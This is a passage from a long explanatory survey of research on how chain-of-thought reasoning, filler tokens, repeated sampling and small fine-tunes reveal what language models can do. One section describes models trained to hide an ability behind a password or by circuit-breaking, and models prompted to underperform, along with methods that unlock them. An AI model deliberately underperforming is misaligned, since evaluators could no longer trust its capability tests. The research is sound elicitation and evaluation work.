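Greenblatt also let Opus 4.5 reason about the competition problems for up to 12,000 tokens, and it solved 90.6% of them, compared with 45.2% when it had to answer at once. Reasoning therefore raised the score by 45.4 points. Repeating the problem five times raised it by 6.0 points, about 13% as much, and counting to 300 raised it by 5.8.

Counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%, slightly less than counting to 300, so a shortage of filler doesn't explain the difference. Nearly 40 of the 45 points therefore depended on the model writing tokens that suited the problem.

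Added computation may explain more than 13% of the gain, because filler mainly tests parallel computation. Written steps also add serial computation, which contributes to the other 87%. That 87% also includes the benefits of choosing a method, checking the result and starting again after a mistake, and the experiment can't separate these contributions. Some of the 13% may come from repeats helping the model read the problem, rather than from added computation.

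The proportion also depends on training. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 to use written reasoning, but its ability to use filler seems to have emerged without being trained for. Pfau and colleagues' small network got about 90% of the benefit of written steps from filler, but the task suited filler and the training was designed for it. Baherwani and colleagues tried both imitation and reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B to use filler better, and found no advantage that held up in testing. It isn't clear how far training could raise the proportion in a general-purpose model.

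*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang, 2026) addresses the remaining 87% by varying the length of real reasoning. Wang sampled several solutions to the same question from each of 25 models and paired a shorter solution with a longer one that followed the same plan. In models that had learned to reason through their own training, the extra tokens made essentially no difference to accuracy. In other models, when longer solutions did better, the gain was associated with extra checking rather than extra words. Longer reasoning seems to help when the added tokens carry out or check a step, which counting to 300 can't do.

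## Experiments that separate stored facts from combining them

Suppose a tester asks a model where John Lennon's widow was born, and the model names the wrong city. The model may not have stored the fact that Lennon's widow is Yoko Ono, or the fact that Ono was born in Tokyo. Or it may have stored both facts but failed to combine them. To find out which, the tester asks about each fact separately, then asks the combined question twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once allowing written steps. If the model answers both separate questions correctly but gets the combined question right only with written steps, a missing fact can't explain why its immediate answer was wrong.

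Researchers call this a two-hop question. To answer it in one forward pass, the network has to identify Ono in an early layer and then look up her birthplace in a later one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that models often identify the linking person, but their later layers then fail to use the result.

Questions about famous people are poor tests of whether a model combines facts, because it may be able to take a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" probably occur together in many training texts, so a model could answer correctly without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose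 starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

### Invented couples

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (first circulated as "The Two-Hop Curse"), Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided shortcuts by inventing 693 sets of facts, each giving a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They then trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 rewordings of each question and answer.

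For 450 of the sets, the training covered both the separate facts and the combined question, with and without written steps, so the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it covered only the separate facts, and the combined questions served as the test. All four models did well on these questions when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy stayed at chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where this could be measured, the correct city was hardly more probable than a city picked at random from the other answers, so choosing differently among the models' likely outputs wouldn't have helped.

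One possible cause is that the network stores the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage, so it identifies Hay too late to look up her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama to store marriages in its lower layers and birthplaces in higher ones, but accuracy remained at chance. Rewarding the network for representing the spouse in an intermediate layer didn't help with new couples either.

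Llama did combine invented facts without written steps when both facts appeared in the same training document, or in the prompt among facts about ten other couples. It also sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real. After learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and correctly answered about 20% of the combined questions without written steps. No earlier text mentioned these people, so this is good evidence that the model combined the facts.

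Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in the linking name. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer about Russ, and separately learns to read "Hay" in a question about her birthplace. The internal form that is good for producing the name may be useless for looking up the birthplace. Writing the name solves this, because the model then reads its own output. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) supports this idea with its finding that transformers could answer new two-hop questions in one pass after training on added examples that map the linking item to itself. Their explanation would also fit the success with Scala, a word that Llama had presumably both read and predicted many times in its original training.

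Facts added in later training might behave differently from facts learned at the start. Karmim, Martí and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy (*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, 2026). The models recalled about 97% of the single facts but answered only about 1% of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's friend was born.

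Karmim and colleagues then added combined facts about some of the people to the initial training. With the best mixture, accuracy for those people reached 76%, even on questions left out of the later question-and-answer training. For everyone else it stayed at 1–2%. They conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. Their largest model had only 774 million weights, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

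### Was she born in an even month?

Sometimes a model has to write down even a single fact before using it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, also trained models on 100,000 invented biographies, such as that of Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications. The models could recall nearly every birth date and 98% of the subjects people had studied.

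Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models to answer questions about these facts, such as whether Anya was born in an even-numbered month, or whether her subject was "luckier" than someone else's according to an arbitrary ranking of 100 subjects. They trained some models only to answer immediately, while others also saw examples that stated the relevant fact before the answer. They then tested the models on people who hadn't appeared in these questions during training.

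| Question | People in the training questions | Baseline | Immediate answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd birth month | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Even or odd birth month | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which birth month is later | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which subject is luckier | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

A rule that sorts months into even and odd needs only twelve entries, but the models needed tens of thousands of examples to apply it reliably without first writing down the month. Practicing with the fact written out didn't teach them to answer without writing it. When asked which subject was luckier, models trained on examples with and without the written facts scored 99.6% when they wrote the subjects down first and 55.0% when they didn't.

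Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-4, a larger model, could apply the rule itself. It could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt was even without writing the sum. But it did barely better than guessing at comparing the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that this weakness might be inherent in generative language models and hard to overcome by making them larger.

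### What newer models can do at once

Larger and newer models have since improved considerably. Greenblatt followed up the filler-token experiments with *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, which tests chains of real but unrelated facts. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall that rubidium's atomic number is 37 and that Roger Martin du Gard won the prize in 1937. A three-hop question might also ask for the winner's date of birth. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

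| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, count to 300 | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, count to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 scored only 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. None of the models did clearly better than chance on four hops, though newer models have gone further. Gemini's figures are less certain because testers can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

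Missing knowledge explains few of the failures, at least in Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined ones when it could reason in writing, but it did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately. It also had enough layers for the task. When the prompt contained a lookup table for every hop, and repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The hard part seems to be retrieving one fact from the weights and using it to retrieve another.

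Retrieving facts in parallel is easier. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written steps. One of Gao's test questions was to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly without written steps in all 128 attempts, though earlier models may have needed them. An experiment showing that a model needs written steps is therefore evidence about that model, and a newer one may be able to do the same work in one pass.

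### Facts that a model holds but doesn't say

With a single fact, there is nothing to combine. If a better prompt brings out the right answer, it might seem obvious that the model already had the knowledge and the prompt revealed it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to measure such hidden knowledge. They collected correct and incorrect answers to each question, gave every answer a score, and defined the model's knowledge as

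*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

They calculated *K* from two kinds of score. External scores came from the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would call an answer true. Internal scores came from a simple classifier trained on other questions to recognise correct answers from the model's hidden states. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal *K* exceeds the highest external *K*.

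Across about 1,700 questions, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% in a Llama model to 57% in a Gemma model. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to add the correct answer to the list themselves in those cases. Recognising an answer is easier than coming up with it, so this result shows that the weights contain information about the fact, but it doesn't show that some prompt would get the model to state it.

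Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where Oasis played their first gig, using a method that doesn't need access to the network's internals. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it after reading the part of the article that leads up to it. They count it as known if the model can also answer four separate questions about it, two of which reverse the fact, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

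GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning switched on, that share fell to 11–12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. This suggests reasoning mostly helped the models find facts they had already stored. However, the article text may provide clues as well as a familiar context, so the test could overstate how much a model has stored.

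Calderon and colleagues found that the models answered the same question correctly more consistently with reasoning on. If the improvement came from variety, their answers would have been more scattered, so extra attempts don't explain it.

### Why reasoning helps with a single fact

Recalling a fact, such as the year someone joined a hall of fame, involves no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two ways reasoning could still help. The extra tokens might give the network more computation, or the model might write related facts that help it retrieve the answer.

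To test for computation, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. These are the scores for a single attempt on two sets of factual questions:

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The empty text produced about 77% of the gain on the first set and 87% on the second. These shares are approximate because the scores for full reasoning leave out 2.5% and 3.9% of the questions. Some of the gain may come from switching the model into its reasoning mode, whatever the text. But repeating "Let me think." helped more than writing it once, so at least part of the benefit came from the extra length. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

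To test whether recalling related facts helps the model answer, the researchers extracted the facts from its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla. With the facts it had recalled about the other kings, it correctly named Birendra. With meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across the test, facts helped considerably more than meaningless text, even when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer.

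Gekhman and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of reasoning comes from related facts. That seems to conflict with the table, but they focus on how often at least one of up to 100 answers is correct, and give most weight to large numbers of attempts. Empty text may be enough to make the model give an answer that was already fairly likely, while related facts may matter more for answers it would otherwise almost never give. So the share of the benefit that comes from each depends on whether the tester counts one attempt or many.

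The related facts come from the model's own weights, but writing them out also adds computation, so both explanations apply. Writing out false facts can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this gap exists because the model makes more mistakes on hard questions, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

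In contrast to these gains, *To CoT or not to CoT?* found little benefit outside calculation, perhaps because many of its knowledge questions were multiple-choice. A model that sees the right answer among the options doesn't have to retrieve it unaided.

A prompt could therefore raise the score on the question about Lennon's widow by improving the model's recall or by helping it combine facts. If the model can name Ono's birthplace only after some reasoning, the prompt helped with recall. If it can state each fact immediately but needs to write down "Yoko Ono" before it can name the city, writing the name helped it combine them. Recall and combination can also affect each other. When Greenblatt used only facts that seemed better known, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, perhaps because easier recall left more of the network's layers for the next hop. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from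 60% to 53%, so the same facts may not be easier for every model.

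## Models trained to hide an ability, and measures of what unlocks it

If a new prompt raises a model's score from 20% to 40%, the tester can't tell whether 40% is the model's limit or whether a better prompt would raise the score to 80%. To judge an elicitation method (any way of getting a model to show its best performance), testers need to know that limit in advance. Some researchers therefore train models to hide an ability, keep a way to switch it back on, and measure how much of the ability other methods recover.

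### An ability behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it, much as linguists distinguish performance from competence. A model possesses an ability if some "reasonable" prompt would get it to answer a representative set of questions well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself provide the ability, so it could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

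Researchers trained models to hide an ability by using two sets of examples. The models learned to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights imitated a Pythia model with 1 billion when the password was missing, so it would score poorly on an ordinary programming test.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to unlock the models without the password, mainly by fine-tuning them (training them further) on correct solutions. The tasks were writing programs, solving competition maths problems, explaining errors in code, and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. On tasks with long answers, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than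 a whole solution and is easier to memorise.

Training on one solution can't teach a model to program, so it must have restored an ability that was still in the weights. Training on solutions from one area of maths also unlocked the other areas. Fine-tuning even recovered abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password.

The quality of the solutions mattered. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up scoring higher than Llama but lower than it did with the password. When the researchers had no solutions and could only mark the locked model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked if enough of those answers were right to begin with.

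A lock added at the end of training might be unusually easy to remove. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Without the password, half of the 32 functions did nothing. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned the functions before being locked, but the number was still small.

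### Which methods open the lock

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built a tougher lock using circuit-breaking, which disrupts the network's internal activity instead of teaching it to imitate a weaker model. They tested prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the internal activity. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of locked model, while steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning worked against the new lock. They recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access.

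Steering greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B's maths score in the experiment by He and colleagues, but it failed here. A method that works on one model can therefore fail to unlock an ability that is certainly present in another.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested more methods on the same two kinds of lock. They used two versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy without the password. In prefilling, the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply.

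| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
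| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

No method was best in every case. With prefilling, one circuit-broken model scored 60.8% and the other scored 25.4%, about what guessing among four options would give. A tester who tried only prefilling on the second model could easily have concluded that it lacked the ability.

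On the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a good prompt, which seems to contradict the advice from Hofstätter and colleagues. This is probably because Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only a small number of correct answers, whereas the earlier experiments had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning results also varied widely from run to run.

The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which targets attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text. They looked for heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when a model underperformed, and trained small adjustments to those heads alone.

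They also studied models with no lock, whose prompts gave them a reason to answer badly. Llama-3.3-70B scored 20.0% on MMLU when given such a prompt with five solved examples. Switching off the selected heads at the last token of the prompt raised the score to 47.1%. This is a clear case of revealed ability, because the network did slightly less computation. But choosing the heads requires comparing the model's activity under honest and dishonest instructions.

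### How far a lock resembles an ordinary failure

Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways in which their locked models may differ from ordinary ones such as text-davinci-002, which nobody trained to hide its arithmetic. A lock can depend on one simple condition, while whether an ordinary ability appears may depend on the context in far more complicated ways. They had also trained each model specifically to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to bring out than an ordinary unused one. The locked models' weak answers were also real attempts at the task, so reinforcement learning had something to reward.

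*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares models' answers to several wordings of each question. The number of questions models got right under every wording was lower than their average across wordings, and the number they got right under at least one was higher. The study treats this highest figure as latent knowledge, but each extra wording is also an extra attempt, so some of the extra correct answers may be luck. The gap was widest for models of middling ability and narrower for the strongest ones.

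*Structured but Silent* (2026) measures a gap between what a model's hidden states contain and what it writes. The task was to label, on three scales, which abilities a user's query calls for. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, had not been trained to hide this ability. Classifiers trained on its hidden states got all three labels right for 94.0% of queries, while the model itself did so for 68.0% when prompted with four examples. The comparison favours the classifiers, because their training may have conveyed what the labels meant better than four examples could.

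Locked models are therefore most useful for testing the methods. If a method can't recover an ability that a locked model is known to have, its failure on an ordinary model is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability. That failure is better evidence if the method works on locked models, though an ordinary ability may still be harder to reach than a locked one.

### An ability that prompts reach late

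Abilities can also become hidden without anyone intending it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, tracked this in small image generators during training. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen.

When plainly asked for small blue circles, the models from some of the five training runs could draw them after about 8,000 training steps, while others never could. When the researchers strengthened the part of the model's internal signal that represents a concept such as "blue", the models from all five runs could draw them from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour in the request, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), worked from about the same point.

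Neither method worked before about 6,000 steps, so the intervention didn't supply the ability by itself. The researchers also put the component that processes requests from a fully trained model into earlier versions. Those versions could then follow a plain request from roughly 6,000 steps onward. The later training seems mainly to have connected ordinary requests to something the model could already draw.

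A test on photographs of celebrities gave a more extreme result. After 2 million training steps, the model still could not draw a woman in a hat on a plain request, but with an internal intervention it could do so from about step 500,000.

The interventions changed the signals in the network but not the number of processing steps, so added computation doesn't explain these results. Park and colleagues suggest that language models have similar hidden abilities, citing the large gains from chain-of-thought prompts on the BIG-Bench tests. That evidence is weaker than their own experiments, because a chain of thought also adds many forward passes. Their main experiments are limited too, since they used very simple pictures with only a few attributes that could vary independently.

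### Measuring what training adds, in bits

Nobody has a password that would reveal an ordinary model's full ability, but the amount the model has to learn before it succeeds may show how much was missing. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a measure.

They start from the model's loss on an answer, which is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct one. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits, and certainty gives 0. The excess description length, or EDL, of training on *n* examples is

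EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the average loss of the finished model on new examples.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same questions. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, and both copies train on each answer before she sends the next. An answer the model already expects takes few bits to send. The sum of the losses is the length of the whole message. The second term is the number of bits it would take to send *n* new answers using the finished model. The difference is the useful information that training has put into the weights.

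Combining two of their toy cases shows why elicitation needs few bits and teaching needs many. Suppose the task is to decode 100 code words, each of which stands for one of 64 symbols. One model memorised eight complete codebooks in its original training and only has to identify which is in use. If the eight books give eight different symbols for the first code word, the model gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/8, so its loss is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. That example identifies the book, so every later loss is zero and the model's EDL stays at 3 bits however many examples follow.

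Another model has never been trained on a codebook. Each code word takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits the first time it appears and none after that, so learning all 100 takes 600 bits. If the examples come at random, about 63 different code words appear in the first 100 examples, which together take about 380 bits. The other 37 are still unlearned, so new examples would require 2.2 bits each on average, or 220 bits for a hundred. The model's EDL at that point is about 380 − 220 = 160 bits.

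| Training examples | EDL if the model has memorised eight codebooks | EDL if it has never seen one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 bits (0.3 per example) | 3 bits (0.3 per example) |
| 100 | 3 bits (0.03 per example) | about 160 bits (1.6 per example) |
| 1,000 | 3 bits (0.003 per example) | about 600 bits (0.6 per example) |

After ten examples, the total number of bits is the same for both models, but the one with the memorised books can now decode everything, while the other has learned about ten code words. The bits must therefore be compared with the improvement they bring. The information gained per example falls from the start in elicitation, whereas in teaching it can rise at first, as the model learns enough pieces to do well on new examples, and fall later.

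If the symbols were random every time, both terms in the formula would be 6*n* bits and the EDL would be zero. A model might memorise the training examples, but this wouldn't help it with new ones.

Donoway and colleagues also warn that a yes-or-no answer can convey more than one bit. If only one of eight possible rules gives "yes" to a question, "yes" has a probability of 1/8 and conveys 3 bits. Such answers are rare, though, and the average over both answers can't exceed one bit. By the same reasoning, the answer to a four-option question conveys at most two bits on average, which may partly explain why MMLU took so many more examples to unlock than programming.

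### Does the measure work on real models?

In experiments on Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models, Donoway and colleagues report that the expected patterns appeared in arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most convincing test, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operators. This reduced the information it needed on a later task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and changed the pattern from that of teaching to that of elicitation. As with a password-locked model, the researchers knew the model had the skill because they had trained it in.

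*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the evidence to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits of information in a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more.

EDL depends on the training method, so comparing models is fair only if they are trained the same way. It also counts anything the model learns that improves prediction, including the format of the answer. A model that learns to write "The answer is 9" instead of "9" shows an early burst of learning unrelated to arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. A low EDL doesn't necessarily mean that training revealed a hidden ability, because training that teaches the model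 almost nothing also gives a low EDL.

### Changing a hundred numbers out of billions

A cruder way to limit how much a model can learn is to limit how many of its parameters can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, which is far too little to store the knowledge of language and subject matter that these tasks require. Most of that knowledge must have been in the model already.

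Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further and let each trained number control a fixed pattern of changes across the network. With 13 such numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised it to only 83%. The researchers suspect that a model learning from written solutions also has to store details that don't matter, because nothing marks which parts of a solution are important.

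The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates the effect of the 26 bytes. Another evaluation that Morris and colleagues cite scored the model at 88.2% before this training, and Pushkin and colleagues got about the same score with only the question as the prompt. Much of the gain on GSM8K may therefore have come from matching the test's prompt and answer format better. On a set of six maths tests, most of them harder, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for training all 7.6 billion. Morris and colleagues add that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their original training, which would make the skill easier to bring out.

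In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) put prompts, training data and changes to the weights on one scale. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They define the information a model contains about the task as how much shorter that program can be when it can use the model.

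Under this definition, a network with random weights gets little or no credit for universal computation because the user has to supply the whole algorithm, while a trained model that needs only a short prompt gets a lot.

Nobody can calculate the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that worked well. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes or less was enough for strong performance. Models with only their initial training could often reach their best scores, but typically needed megabytes or gigabytes of extra information. After the later stages of training, far shorter programs gave the same performance. Whether an ability is latent may therefore be a matter of degree, measured by how much information it takes to bring it out.

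### How much a six-token phrase can carry

The same reasoning gives a limit on the information in "Let's think step by step", though this is a back-of-the-envelope estimate, not a published result. The phrase is six tokens long in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which has about 50,000 tokens. Choosing one token from 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so six tokens can carry at most about 94 bits. The true figure is lower because the phrase is ordinary English and most six-token sequences are nonsense.

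In the codebook example, 94 bits would cover only 15 of the 100 code words. The multiplication table is a closer comparison. The products of the digits from 2 to 9 make up 36 separate facts, which would take more than 200 bits to state if they were arbitrary. Because arithmetic follows rules, a short program can generate the whole table, but the phrase doesn't contain such a program, and a model would already need to be able to run one. The model also has to understand questions about apples and chocolates, which takes far more information.

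The phrase therefore can't have taught text-davinci-002 arithmetic when it raised the model's score on MultiArith. This is a strong argument against the view that the prompt supplied the missing information, but it is much weaker for prompts with worked examples. Eight examples of 100 tokens each could carry up to about 12,500 bits, enough to convey a method. Wang, Min and colleagues had to replace the method in the examples with a wrong one to show that the method mattered less than it seemed.

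A short phrase can add a lot of computation, so counting bits doesn't provide a similar argument against added computation. With greedy decoding, the question, the phrase and the weights determine the working that the model writes, so the working contains no information from outside. But writing it can still add hundreds of forward passes.

The other measures leave the same question open. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of a program, not how long it runs. In the training runs by Morris and colleagues, models with more trainable numbers tended to write longer answers as well as better ones, so part of their gain may have come from extra steps. If a few bits are enough to unlock an ability, that is good evidence that the weights already contained the method, but it doesn't show that the model could have used the method without writing anything down.

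The MMLU test by Greenblatt and colleagues more clearly separates revealing an ability from adding computation. Their locked model answered without a chain of thought both with and without the password, so the password brought out better answers with hardly any extra tokens.

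## Repeated sampling, and models compared before and after training

Even without a password, a tester can ask the same question many times to look for an ability that a single answer doesn't show. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will usually fail a test that allows one attempt and usually pass a test that allows 64. The weights and the prompt are the same in both tests, so the difference comes entirely from the extra attempts. Researchers disagree about whether occasional success counts as an ability, especially when they compare a model before and after reinforcement learning.

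### What pass@k measures

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@64 of 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%, on that problem. Blind guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so its pass@16 is 1 − 0.75^16, or about 99%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

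Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate it from samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that simply putting the observed share of correct answers into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Suppose *p* is one half and a tester draws two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. The formula gives 0% when both samples are wrong (a quarter of the time), 75% when one is correct (half the time), and 100% when both are correct (a quarter of the time). These estimates average 62.5%.

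The paper's remedy is to draw *n* samples, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number of correct ones, *c*. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that include at least one correct answer:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In the example, this gives 0% if both samples are wrong and 100% otherwise, which averages to the correct 75%.

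### Ability, luck or search

If one of many samples contains the correct answer, the model may sometimes reason its way to the solution, or it may have guessed luckily. Lucky guesses can matter even on tests that aren't multiple-choice. Every answer in the AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at a problem would have about a 23% chance of including the right answer. Luck matters much less in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

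A third possibility is that repeated sampling is a search, which is useful only if something can recognise the right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an early large-scale study of sampling, measured how much this matters. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The software's own tests could pick out the successful attempts, so the model and the tests together could fix 56% of the faults.

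Most maths problems don't come with such a checker. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted problems from MATH, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose a single answer to each problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. Nearly all the additional correct answers were therefore useless to anyone who didn't already know the solution.

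Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample per problem and 57% with 10,000. Yet no Pythia model, even one with 12 billion weights, solved any of the programming competition problems with 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training. Luck could also explain part of the contrast, because any correct final number counts as a success on MATH. Brown and colleagues add that a model that gives every text some probability, as Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM does, would solve every problem with unlimited samples.

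### What reinforcement learning changes

In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each training problem several times and software checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, which reliably raises pass@1. To test whether the model already had the ability before training, researchers give the base model many attempts at the same problems. If it solves them too, training may only have made rare solutions common.

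Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison with Qwen and Llama models on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models they started from overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts.

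An invented example with two problems shows how the order can reverse:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 86% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

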